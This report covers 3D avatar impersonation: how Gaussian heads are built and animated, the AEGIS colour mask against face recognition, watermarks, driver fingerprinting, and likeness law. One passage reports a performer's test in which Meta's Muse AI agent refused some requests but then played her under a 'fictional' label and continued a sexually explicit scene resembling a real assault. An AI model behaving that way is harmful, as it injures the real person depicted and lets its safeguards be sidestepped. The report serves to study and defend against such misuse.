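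pixel colour = c₁·α₁ + c₂·α₂·(1 − α₁) + c₃·α₃·(1 − α₁)·(1 − α₂) + …

Here c is a blob's colour and α is its opacity at that pixel. If the front blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, they supply 60% and 20% of the colour, and whatever lies behind them supplies the remaining 20%.

To build the avatar, software draws the blobs, compares the result with real pictures of the person, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. It also ties them to a model of the head such as FLAME, which has separate controls for head shape, pose and expression. Opening the model's mouth, for example, moves the blobs on the lips. Anyone who has the finished file can make the avatar smile, blink and turn its head, and can draw it from any angle.

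Some generators need only one photograph. *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting* (Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes GAGAvatar, which turns a single picture into a Gaussian head that moves in real time. Mallory might therefore produce a likeness of Nadia without getting her file, although the software would have to estimate what the photograph doesn't show.

An avatar's facial movements can come from anyone's face. *Universal Facial Encoding of Codec Avatars from VR Headsets* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta's researchers animate a photorealistic avatar using the cameras on a consumer headset. An encoder turns the cameras' slanted, partial views of the wearer's face into an expression code of 256 numbers. The receiving device combines this code with data about the avatar's appearance and draws the face. The code has the same meaning for every avatar,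 so one person's smile can appear on another person's face, as Bai and colleagues demonstrated. The system can let Nadia speak through her avatar, but nothing in the expression code itself ties it to her face.

### Why face checks accept a copy

Online identity checks often ask people to turn their heads or change expression, because a printed photograph can't. A copied avatar can do both.

The recognition software behind such a check turns a picture of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 512) that represents the face. It compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

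s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result depends only on the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The software declares a match if s reaches a threshold. In the experiments described below, the recogniser IR152 had a threshold of 0.256, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Unmasked avatars had an average similarity of 0.611 to a reference picture of the same person, so a typical one would pass. After masking, the average was 0.041, about as close to 0 as it would be for two random directions.

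### How AEGIS masks an avatar

*AEGIS* (Wolkiewicz, Pechko and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of masking to Gaussian avatars. It slightly changes the base colours of the avatar's blobs so that recognition software no longer matches the avatar to its owner, while people still see the same face.

Let C⁰ be the original base-colour coefficients and C the changed ones. Let v be a viewing angle and s̄(C, v) the similarity between the changed avatar seen from v and the original seen from the front, averaged over several recognisers. AEGIS looks for

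C* = the C that minimises E_v[s̄(C, v)], with |Cᵢ − Cᵢ⁰| ≤ ε for every coefficient i

where E_v is the average over viewing angles up to about 29 degrees up, down, left or right. The averaging matters because a colour pattern that confuses a recogniser from the front may fail when the head turns.

The program finds C* in 200 steps. At each step, it draws the avatar from five random angles and works out whether raising or lowering each coefficient would reduce the similarity. It then moves every coefficient a small, fixed amount in that direction. If a coefficient ends up more than ε from its original value, the program moves it back to the limit.

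In AEGIS, ε limits how much the colours can change, and a larger value hides the face better. It is not the ε of differential privacy, and AEGIS has no mathematical guarantee. In the usual Gaussian format, an ε of 0.2 lets each colour channel of a blob shift by up to about 6% of its full range.

Wolkiewicz and colleagues recommend a version that varies this limit by area. It allows 1.3 times the normal change around the eyes and 1.2 times on the nose, where recognisers focus most, but only 0.7 times on the skin and 0.4 times on the scalp, where blotches would be easy to see.

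They also tried changing other properties of the blobs on ten avatars. Moving the blobs hid the identity but visibly damaged the face. Changing their opacity left the face almost intact, but the recogniser still accepted every avatar. Only changing the base colour worked well for both hiding the identity and preserving the face.

### What the masking achieved

Wolkiewicz and colleagues tested AEGIS on avatars of 60 people. They optimised each mask against three of four recognisers and tested it on the fourth. They set each recogniser's threshold to give a false-accept rate of 0.1% and compared front views of the avatars with real pictures of their owners.

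All four recognisers accepted every unmasked avatar, but with the recommended mask they accepted only three of 240 comparisons (1.25%). The mask also made owners harder to identify through face search. The researchers compared each avatar with embeddings of the 60 owners and 10,177 celebrities. The owner always ranked first when the avatar was unmasked, but masking reduced this to 0.8% of searches, with the owner in the top 50 in 6.3%.

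The table compares AEGIS with methods for masking flat pictures. SSIM measures how similar the masked picture is to the original, with 1 meaning identical.

| Method | Accepted as owner | Owner in top 50 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| AEGIS, recommended | 1.3% | 6.3% | 0.93 |
| AEGIS, even budget of 0.2 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.88 |
| IdentityDP | 1.7% | 17.1% | 0.81 |
| MetricSVD | 3.3% | 25.6% | 0.67 |
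| WeakDiffPure | 3.8% | 13.9% | 0.80 |
| FaceAnonSimple | 5.0% | 22.5% | 0.81 |
| Fawkes | 5.4% | 20.4% | 0.87 |
| LowKey | 12.5% | 39.6% | 0.85 |
| PixelDP | 27.9% | 52.5% | 0.04 |

IdentityDP, MetricSVD and PixelDP add noise with a differential privacy guarantee, and the table shows each at its more private setting. The comparison is not entirely fair to them or to FaceAnonSimple, because they are designed to replace or obscure the person's likeness, while AEGIS is designed to keep it. Fawkes and LowKey are more comparable, since they also make small changes meant to fool only software, but they are too slow for live use. On the researchers' laptop, LowKey processed about one frame a second and Fawkes about one every two seconds. AEGIS computes its mask once, and the masked avatar then ran at about 120 frames a second. A mask applied to the picture also leaves the avatar file unchanged,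 so a thief could render the avatar again without the mask.

Front-view tests overstate how well AEGIS protects an avatar, because an attacker with the file can search for the angle at which the mask works worst. The researchers drew each avatar from 81 angles. On average, a recogniser accepted 36% of the 60 masked avatars (about 22) from at least one angle. Testing more angles also creates more chances for a false match, but at a false-accept rate of 0.1%, this would explain matches for at most about 8% of the avatars. The rest reflects identity that the mask failed to hide. A mask with an even budget of 0.2 reduced the 36% to 18%, and a budget of 0.3 reduced it to 3% but damaged the picture more.

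Whether 36% is acceptable depends on the face check. Mallory can choose any angle for a face search, but a check that tells him where to look determines most of the angles. Wolkiewicz and colleagues tested recognition software rather than complete login services, so they did not measure how often a masked copy would pass a real check with several prompts.

The researchers tested one commercial recogniser, Face++, on front views. It gave unmasked avatars an average confidence of 93.9 out of 100, far above its recommended threshold of 62.3, and accepted all of them. The recommended mask lowered the average to 46.2, and Face++ accepted only two of the 60 avatars (3.3%). This is useful evidence because the researchers had no access to the system's internals.

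The recommended mask is weaker against an attacker who cleans up the picture. Across 49 kinds of image editing, IR152 accepted an average of 4.8% of the masked avatars. The most effective edit combined noise removal, AI face restoration and compression, and raised the rate to 15%. All these edits were made to the finished picture, so the tests do not cover an attacker who has the avatar's file and changes its colours directly, perhaps by running the same optimisation in reverse to bring the avatar closer to a photograph of Nadia.

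### What the mask costs and what it leaves open

The recommended mask changed the picture by about six brightness levels out of 255 on average. An attribute classifier gave the masked and unmasked avatars the same gender in 91% of cases and the same emotion in about 80%, but the same racial category in only about 46%. Wolkiewicz and colleagues think the colour changes shift skin tone, which the classifier seems to use. The classifier's results may not match how people would see the avatar, but a user could reasonably object to a privacy tool that changes her skin colour. The researchers measured likeness with software, so the study doesn't show how many users would notice or mind.

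AEGIS also works only against systems that use colour images. It leaves the shape of the head unchanged, so a system that measures depth could still recognise the avatar. And because the mask is supposed to leave Nadia recognisable to people, it does not protect Omar, who would still mistake Mallory for Nadia if Mallory wore a masked copy of Nadia's avatar at a party.

The mask protects only the file that contains it. Someone has to apply it before the avatar leaves Nadia's device or the maker's server, and a thief can still use an unmasked original stored elsewhere. Mallory could also use a generator such as GAGAvatar to make a new, unmasked avatar from one of Nadia's public photographs.

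### Watermarks for 3D avatars

A watermark could help show where a copied avatar came from. For Gaussian avatars, a common method adds small offsets to the blobs' colour coefficients and trains a decoder to read a message from them, such as an account number. *SemGuard* (2026) uses this method and does not change the blobs' position, shape, opacity or movement. A moving avatar looks different in every frame, so *SemGuard*'s decoder averages visual features from several frames before it reads the message.

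What a watermark can prove depends partly on where the decoder reads it. SemGuard reads pictures of the avatar, which is all Omar has during a call. *SHield* (2026) instead reads the mark once from the stored file, so movement can't disturb it. Its mark is also faint, changing pictures by about one brightness level out of 255 or less. But the decoder needs the file, so SHield would help a platform that inspects uploads more than a person watching a video. *NGS-Marker* (2026) also reads the 3D data, and can work even when a thief has taken only part of an avatar. The paper criticises most earlier methods for protecting only the pictures, which leaves the blobs open to misuse.

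Tracing a leak requires marking each recipient's copy with a different message. If everyone in a room receives the same marked file, the mark shows that a copy is Nadia's but not who leaked it. Older methods have to adjust the avatar again for every new message, which would be too slow for a busy platform. *MarkSplatter* (Huang, Luo et al., 2025) avoids this with a network that adds any message in a single pass. Two recipients could still compare their copies and try to remove the differences.

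*Intellectual Property Protection for 3D Gaussian Splatting Assets* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 ways to protect Gaussian objects and scenes. Twenty-two hide information or reveal tampering, which helps an owner only after someone has misused the file. The other two try to stop AI tools from editing the file. None is designed to stop a person from displaying or controlling a copied avatar.

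The survey also describes several ways to lose a mark. Compression can remove marks that sit in fine detail. A thief can delete a message stored in extra data attached to the blobs without changing how the avatar looks. Statistical tests can detect marks in the colour coefficients, so a thief can learn where to attack. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers had hardly explored attacks that use generative models to clean or redraw a marked object. *4D-GSW* (2026), a method for moving scenes, becomes slightly less reliable when extreme movement breaks a shape apart, though this rarely happens with a talking head.

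Even a perfect watermark wouldn't help Omar detect Mallory, because it would correctly identify the avatar as Nadia's, which is what Mallory wants him to believe. A platform can use the watermark better by blocking any account from uploading an avatar that carries another account's number. If the watermark survived, this would stop some impersonation on that platform, but it wouldn't stop impersonation on other platforms or with a new avatar made from a photograph.

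Developers of avatar software have begun planning to watermark its output. *OMG-Avatar* (2026), which presents a method for making a Gaussian head from one picture, includes a promise to add a visible watermark and a plan for an invisible one. A visible watermark warns viewers that content is generated, which is useful in an ordinary video, but they learn little from it in a virtual world where everyone is an avatar. A watermark and AEGIS may also damage each other, because both change the colour coefficients.

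### Checking who controls the avatar

To detect Mallory controlling someone else's avatar, a check has to look at how the face moves. Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues named this task avatar fingerprinting in their 2024 paper, *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos*. Researchers use "target" for the person the avatar looks like and "driver" for the person who moves it. An avatar is genuine if they are the same person.

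Ordinary deepfake detectors can't tell whether an avatar's owner is driving it. They look for traces that generation software leaves in a video, but an avatar contains the same traces whoever drives it, as Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing*.

Their own method removes the avatar's appearance by subtraction. A network turns each video frame into a set of features f, which they treat as the sum of a steady appearance a and a changing movement μ. Subtracting one frame from the next gives

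f₂ − f₁ = (a + μ₂) − (a + μ₁) = μ₂ − μ₁

so the appearance cancels out. The remaining changes go to a second network, which learns to give similar embeddings to videos with the same driver. In practice appearance isn't perfectly steady, so the cancellation is only approximate.

Other methods track points on the face. Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tracked 109 points around the eyes, brows, nose, mouth and jaw, joined neighbouring points into a mesh, and used a neural network to learn which parts move together and when. The network learns to give more weight to the most revealing moments, such as a wide mouth movement or a raised eyebrow.

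These studies report AUC, the chance that the system rates a randomly chosen genuine pair of videos as more similar than a randomly chosen impostor pair. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect system scores 100%. In each impostor pair, both videos show the same face, but different people drive them.

The 2025 study used GAGAvatar to animate faces with recordings of actors. Its system scored 83% on one collection of recordings and 75% on another after training on both. Results on the actors' real videos were very similar, which suggests the avatar software was not the main obstacle. Chapariniya and colleagues reported a score of 87.7% on a different collection, using clips of about 2.6 seconds and 35 people who were not in the training data.

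The 2026 benchmark by Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues is larger, with 66,069 videos of 109 people. It includes GAGAvatar, LivePortrait (which bends a photograph to follow the driver's movements) and HunyuanPortrait (which uses diffusion). The best system averaged the scores of three models and reached 93.8% on Gaussian avatars, but it did worse when the test avatars came from a different generator. *Unveil the Mask* (Ogata, Yoshiyama and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop in an October 2026 entry to a public competition on this task.

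| System trained on | AUC, same generator | AUC, different generator |
|---|---|---|
| GAGAvatar | 93.8% | 85.4% to 86.1% |
| HunyuanPortrait | 87.6% | 79.1% to 86.7% |
| LivePortrait | 95.2% | 78.4% to 79.3% |
| Competition generators, Ogata and colleagues | 90.1% | 63.7% |

The first three rows come from the benchmark's larger set of recordings. Ogata and colleagues used separate combinations of models for familiar and unfamiliar generators, so a platform would have to know which kind it was facing to get these results. It is reasonable to assume a familiar generator when Mallory has broken into Nadia's account, because the platform draws the avatar with its own software, but not when he animates a copy with software of his choice.

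Results also depend on what people are doing in the videos. On familiar generators, Ogata and colleagues scored 94.6% when both videos showed someone speaking but only 84.5% when a speaking video had to match a listening one. A check based on Nadia's talking could therefore be less reliable while she sits quietly in a meeting.

### Is 93.8% good enough?

An AUC of 93.8% is far too low for a working login. If the scores of genuine and impostor pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly accepts 14% of impostors would also wrongly reject 14% of owners. At the 0.1% false-accept rate that Wolkiewicz and colleagues used for faces, the check would recognise the real owner only about 18% of the time. At an AUC of 63.7%, the balanced error rate would be about 40%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

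Most of the clips lasted only a few seconds, and a platform could do better by combining evidence over a whole meeting. It could also respond to a low score by asking the user to log in again instead of removing them. A fairly weak check used this way might still expose an intruder who stays for an hour. The studies don't show how much the extra time would help, and a person who moves unusually because she is tired may do so for the entire meeting.

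The impostors in the benchmark were actors who spoke the same sentences with the same emotions as the targets, so a system could not succeed just by detecting differences in what people said. A determined attacker could also practise Nadia's expressions or replay a recording of her movements through her avatar. A check that looks only at movement would likely accept the recording, because the movements are hers. The challenge-response watermark by Che and colleagues addresses replay, but it requires a secret key shared in advance.

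Errors may be more common for some groups than others. On Gaussian avatars, the best system in the 2026 benchmark scored about 95% for people aged 20 to 45 but 82% for those aged 46 to 60. The test included few older people and the gap didn't appear with every generator, so more data is needed to tell whether the weakness is general.

*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) extends these checks to cloned voices, testing whether the person who supplied the speech is also the person whose voice listeners hear. Chapariniya and colleagues describe work by Vahdati and colleagues that identifies the driver directly from the pose and expression codes that AI video-calling systems transmit. A platform could run this check on data it already receives, without recording video of the call.

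To use one of these checks, Nadia has to give up some privacy by letting someone store a sample of how her face moves. If she disguises her facial movements to stay anonymous, the check may reject her as an impostor.

### When the owner lends the avatar

Suppose Nadia is ill and asks her colleague Priya to attend a meeting using Nadia's avatar. The benchmarks by Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues would count Priya as an impostor because she is controlling someone else's avatar. Prashnani and colleagues had framed the task as detecting whether an avatar uses someone's appearance without consent. Facial movements can show that Nadia isn't controlling the avatar, but not whether she agreed to let Priya use it.

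A platform could handle this by letting Nadia register Priya as a permitted driver for one meeting. The check would then compare the movements with Priya's stored sample, so Priya would have to provide one as well. An ordinary login for Priya would be simpler and reveal less about her, but it wouldn't show whether she had handed the headset to somebody else.

Even if Nadia lets Priya use her avatar, other people in the meeting can be deceived. Omar, for example, may tell the avatar something that he would tell Nadia but not Priya. The platform could show both names, as in "Nadia's avatar, controlled by Priya", so that Omar wouldn't have to judge faces or movements. This would work only if the platform had a record that Priya was using the avatar. If Nadia gave Priya her password instead, checking the avatar's movements might be the only way to detect that someone else was controlling it.

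## Who may create an avatar of another person?

In July 2026 Meta released Muse Image, an image generator that could depict people who had not asked to appear. Users of the Meta AI assistant could name a public Instagram account in a prompt and get a picture using the owner's likeness. Meta withdrew the feature three days later, after complaints about consent. Muse Image makes flat pictures rather than avatars, but a company that builds avatars from photographs must also decide whose permission it needs and how to confirm that permission was given.

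### Three days in July

Meta launched the tool on 7 July and included adults' public accounts by default. It left out private accounts and users under 18, according to Fox 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026). Bradbury (2026) explained in *Turn off this Meta setting before someone generates AI images of you* that account owners could opt out by finding a menu called "Sharing and reuse" and turning off separate switches for posts and for Reels, Instagram's short videos. Meta did not notify people when someone generated their likeness, and opting out did not remove pictures that others had already made.

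The talent agency CAA objected the next day. *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026) reported that the agency wanted "clear, documented consent" before any third party used a person's name, image or voice. On 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (Axios, 2026) also quotes the consumer group Public Citizen, which called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. This did not address the main complaint, because a person may also object to a harmless picture made without her consent.

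On 10 July, Meta added a note to its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026). Meta explained that it had wanted to offer a creative tool and give people control over the use of their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark" and was "no longer available". This wording describes a withdrawal, as does the Reuters report by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, although Davison (2026) called it a pause in *Muse highlights privacy, copyright issues in AI training*. SAG-AFTRA welcomed the decision.

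The law firm CMS, in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), points out that the underlying technology was not especially new, since other generators could already make realistic pictures. But Meta had made the source material much easier to get, because users no longer had to find and save someone's photographs. Muse Image still accepts photographs as input, so the withdrawal removed this shortcut but did not settle whether a user may upload a friend's picture.

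### From a picture to a moving likeness

Much of this also applies to 3D avatars. People can make them from public photographs, and some generators need only one picture to produce a moving head. The person pictured may never learn that the avatar exists. Turning off a setting on Instagram later doesn't remove copies already saved on someone else's computer.

Unlike a fake picture, an avatar of another person can be controlled by someone in real time. A fake picture of a woman at a party misrepresents one moment, and viewers can study it for as long as they like. Someone using her avatar can answer questions, make promises and react to her friends, who have to decide on the spot whether they believe it is her.

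A generative model can also supply the avatar's behaviour. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) describes a test by Vanniall, an adult performer who had heard that fans practised talking to her with chatbots. She posed to Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention. Muse gathered facts from her public persona, including her complaints about deepfakes of herself, and agreed to play her, but it refused to make the character someone who never says no. When she suggested that it could infer her consent from her professional work, it refused again, on the grounds that "her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay".

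Even so, Muse created a "fictional" version identical to her, which still used her name and appearance. The conversation became sexually explicit, and Muse continued a scene that resembled a real encounter in which a fan had grabbed her. This was one performer's test, with prompts meant to find the limits, so it shows that the safeguards could fail but not how often they do. She was also testing a likeness of herself, though she had told Muse she was a fan.

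A week before that report, Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced a voice and an animated figure for Muse. 凤凰网's *能和Muse打视频电话了！网友整活，自建动态虚拟形象、让AI角色扮演* (2026) reports that users in the United States can design the figure, choose among hundreds of voices and hold something like a video call with it. In one published example, a white cartoon puppy plays the boss of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and questions him about the jokes he posts online. The examples are cartoons, and neither account describes anyone using the feature to animate a real person. But the product now combines role-play, speech and a moving body, and Vanniall's test went wrong without needing that combination.

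### Faces for hire

*Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) describes online platforms in China where ordinary people can license their faces to producers of AI-generated short dramas. Applicants upload close-ups from the front and side and full-body photographs from the front, side and back. They then prove their identity, set a price and sign an agreement that lists the kinds of content they accept. A single short video can bring in about 100 yuan ($15), though some platforms set a minimum of 500 yuan, and professional actors may ask for several thousand.

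Celebrities' likenesses have more commercial value than most people's. The actress Qi Wei has an AI avatar that stars in an animated series she produces. The veteran actor You Benchang licensed his face and voice for an AI drama before he died. Loyola University Chicago's *Digital Twins and the Right of Publicity* discusses Khaby Lame, a social-media star who authorised a digital twin that can appear in new material without him.

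The Chinese platforms obtain consent and verify the identity of the person giving it, but their contracts protect sellers poorly. Li Yunkai, an intellectual-property lawyer quoted in the article, warns that one authorisation could cover many productions, allow a company to train models on the seller's face, or let it transfer the rights to others. The seller might then appear in a misleading advertisement with little power to stop it. If a company has already trained a model on her face, withdrawing permission may have no effect, for the same reasons that deletion from trained models is hard to confirm. A payment of 100 yuan is poor compensation for these risks, and the income may not last, since producers can now invent a convincing face without licensing one.

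### Few documented cases inside virtual worlds

There is little public evidence of people copying a private individual's likeness inside a shared virtual world. The closest example is an allegation in the Nebraska Attorney General's complaint against Roblox that the platform hosted hundreds of experiences about the convicted music producer Sean Combs. However, Combs is a celebrity, and an experience about him need not contain a realistic avatar of him. Another complaint against the company alleges that adults use avatars and voice-changing software to pose as children, which is a serious deception but does not involve copying a specific person.

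Several things could explain the lack of cases. Most avatars on Roblox are blocky cartoons, and photorealistic ones mostly belong to newer or more expensive systems. A live impersonation also leaves less evidence than a posted video, so a victim might have nothing to show a moderator or a journalist. The lack of cases is therefore only weak evidence that the problem is rare, and it doesn't show how common the problem will be once anyone can make a realistic avatar from a phone picture.

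### When face, gaze and motion data get special protection

Data-protection law governs the information a company uses to build an avatar of another person, and likeness law governs what people may do with the avatar.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Article 9 sets stricter rules for special categories, including health data and biometric data processed to identify someone uniquely. Companies usually satisfy Article 9 by obtaining explicit consent. Article 4 defines biometric data as the product of specific technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms unique identification. Data about how a person moves can therefore qualify, but a photograph does not automatically.

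The company's purpose matters as much as the data. If a platform uses Nadia's head and hand movements to animate her avatar, it is handling ordinary personal data. If it uses the same recording to find her other accounts, Article 9 applies. Article 9 can also apply because movement can reveal information about health. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the stricter rules also cover data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. A company that predicts a user's illness from her movements would therefore have trouble arguing that it holds only coordinates. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a company that could make such a prediction but hasn't.

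Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lists the identifiers it covers, which are fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand geometry or face geometry. It also covers information derived from these if a company uses it to identify someone. A company must give written notice and get a written release before collecting any of this data. Victims can sue without waiting for a regulator, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless.

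| Data | GDPR | Illinois biometric law |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a face | Personal data, not automatically biometric | Excluded |
| Scan of face geometry | Special category if used to identify | Covered |
| Iris scan | Special category if used to identify | Covered |
| Gaze direction | Special category if used to identify or to infer health | Not listed |
| Head and hand movement | Special category if used to identify or to infer health | Not listed |

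The Illinois list of biometric identifiers predates consumer headsets. It omits movement, which can identify one player out of 55,541, but includes a crude scan of a hand's outline. A lawyer could argue that hand tracking involves a scan of hand geometry, but that argument would not cover head movements or gaze.

### Labels and rights over a likeness

**European Union.** The AI Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required anyone who deploys a system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. For an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Article 50 also requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a form that software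 can detect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add this marking, but it proposed no change to the duty to disclose deepfakes.

The Act requires honesty about how content was made, but not the consent of the person shown. Its definition is also hard to apply to avatars. A photorealistic avatar of Nadia in a virtual bar is not presented as camera footage. People might wrongly believe that Nadia is controlling it, but it is uncertain whether a court would count that as appearing falsely "authentic".

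A Danish draft law would use copyright to require a person's consent before anyone makes a realistic digital imitation of them publicly available (European Parliament research service, EPRS, 2026). The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death and would also cover foreigners. The draft was due to take effect on 1 July 2026 but did not. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a new bill on 8 October (Euronews, *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes*, 2026) and hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026). By early December, the lawyer Peter Gustav Olson had called it a new regime in *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026), but his description does not establish that parliament has passed the bill.

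**United States.** The federal Take It Down Act, adopted in May 2025, covers only intimate images. *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, by the law firm Lindahl, contrasts it with the Danish approach. The Act makes it a crime to publish real or generated intimate images of people without their consent, subject to conditions such as harm. Platforms must remove the images and any copies within 48 hours of a request, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Newsroom America reported that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026.

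The Act's definition of a platform mentions games, so it can include virtual worlds built from user content. But the Act covers a generated image only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, so a cartoon avatar of a classmate in a sexual scene could fall outside the Act even if it humiliates her.

The NO FAKES bill is much broader. It would create a federal right for everyone to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Legislators reintroduced the bill on 20 May 2026, the fourth time it had surfaced in about three years (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces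 the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (Office of Senator Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). The bill isn't law yet, and its sponsors will have to start again if both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

Until then, Americans depend largely on state law. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Tennessee strengthened its protection for voices in 2024, and Illinois law has covered unauthorised digital replicas since 2025. California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person convincingly online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The FTC's impersonation rule protects governments and businesses, so it would cover an avatar posing as a bank employee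 but not one posing as Nadia.

Chinese law comes closest to a general requirement of consent. Article 1019 of the Civil Code forbids making, using or publishing a person's likeness without consent, with some exceptions, and specifically mentions forgery by technical means. The lawyer Li Yunkai notes that facial data also count as sensitive under the Personal Information Protection Law. Since January 2023, services that let users edit faces or voices have had to prompt them to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent.

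Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require a visible notice on the opening screen of a generated virtual scene. In April 2026 the internet regulator published draft rules that would require a person's consent before anyone built a digital human from their data, and a clear label whenever the digital human appeared. The draft would also forbid using a digital human to get past an identity check.

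### Leo enters a virtual world as Nadia

A hypothetical case can illustrate how these rules would apply. Leo uploads six photographs of his friend Nadia to an avatar service. He ticks a box that reads "I have permission", although he hasn't asked her, and enters a virtual world using an avatar with her face.

| Rule | What it would do about Leo's avatar |
|---|---|
| GDPR | The service needs a lawful ground to use Nadia's photographs. Leo may need one too if strangers can see the avatar |
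| Illinois biometric law | The service may need Nadia's written release if it scans her face geometry |
| EU AI Act | The service has to mark its output. Leo has to disclose the deepfake only if he acts professionally |
| Take It Down Act | Nothing, unless he publishes realistic intimate images |
| State publicity rights | Usually little, unless he uses her likeness commercially |
| NO FAKES bill | Would give Nadia a claim, but is not law |
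| Danish bill | Would require her consent if he shows the avatar publicly |
| Chinese law | Requires her consent, and the service has to prompt Leo to get it |

Leo's ticked box does not count as Nadia's consent under the GDPR, because consent has to come from the person the data describe. The service might claim a legitimate interest, which is another lawful ground, but it would have to weigh that interest against Nadia's. The regulation may not apply to Leo if he shows the avatar only to a few friends, since it exempts purely personal activity. The Court of Justice decided in 2003 that this exemption does not cover material published to an unlimited audience on the internet. The same reasoning probably applies to an avatar shown in a public room in a virtual world, although the court was considering a web page.

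The Illinois claim is harder to predict. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had posted pictures of him there, and the company computed a "face signature" from each to check for a match with its users. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against him because those signatures could not identify him. Nadia would have a better argument if the service built a detailed model of her head. In the AEGIS tests, face-recognition software matched every unmasked avatar to its owner, so such a model can identify someone.

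Nadia's legal options also depend on what Leo does with the avatar. If he makes his friends laugh for five minutes and deletes the file, most of these rules offer her little in practice. If he asks her colleague for money while posing as her, he commits fraud, which prosecutors can charge without a likeness law. If he uses the avatar to advertise a product, state publicity rights become useful. The case is harder if he spends an evening being rude to strangers as Nadia but earns nothing and publishes nothing intimate. Her reputation suffers, and in much of the United States she would have to fit her complaint into older laws on defamation, harassment or impersonation.

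### Opt-out, opt-in and verified consent

Muse Image used an opt-out. This lets a feature work from the first day, whereas few people would look for a setting that allows strangers to generate images of them. For the same reason, a person's failure to opt out is weak evidence of what they want. An opt-out also protects only people with access to the setting, which excludes someone without an Instagram account who appears in a friend's public photograph. Davison reports a finding by Surfshark, which sells privacy software and so has an interest in the result, that eight of the ten most popular social platforms also turn on consent to AI training by default.

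Under an opt-in rule, the company must get consent before Leo can create an avatar of Nadia. The better way is to ask Nadia directly. An easier way is to have Leo tick a box on her behalf, which shifts blame to him if something goes wrong but stops only people who are unwilling to lie.

Verified consent is meant to establish that the person in the photographs is the person agreeing. China's face-licensing platforms check identity documents against a named seller. To create an Apple Persona, users take off the headset and hold it up so that its cameras can scan their face, so Nadia's holiday pictures would be no use to an impostor. An avatar service could instead ask for a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded photographs. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, that would stop about 999 of every 1,000 people who uploaded photographs of a random stranger. It would work less well against a relative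 who looks like the victim, or an attacker who already has a copied avatar and can make it turn its head on request.

Verification also poses a privacy risk, because comparing the selfie with the photographs is biometric identification and creates the kind of data that Article 9 restricts. A service could reduce the risk by comparing the images on the user's device, deleting the face templates and keeping only a record that the check succeeded. Roblox's facial age check is not a substitute for this comparison, because a user's age doesn't show whose face an avatar copies.

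Proof of identity does not establish what a person agreed to. 404 Media's *Instagram Begins Randomly Showing Users AI-Generated Images of Themselves* describes a user who had edited a selfie with Meta's AI and later found a generated slideshow of himself in his feed. He had supplied the picture himself, but for a different purpose. A useful consent record for an avatar would state who may control it, where, for how long, and whether the company may train AI on it. It should also let the owner cancel these permissions.

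Verified consent seems worth requiring for a realistic avatar that a private person's friends could mistake for her. The damage from impersonation is hard to undo, and verification adds only one step for someone who wants an avatar of herself. The case for requiring it is weaker for cartoon avatars, because they would deceive few people and face matching might not work on them.

### Parody and other protected speech

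A rule that always required a person's consent to create an avatar of them would let politicians block caricatures of themselves. A comedian who plays a prime minister on a virtual stage will not get the prime minister's written consent, yet most democracies protect this kind of satire.

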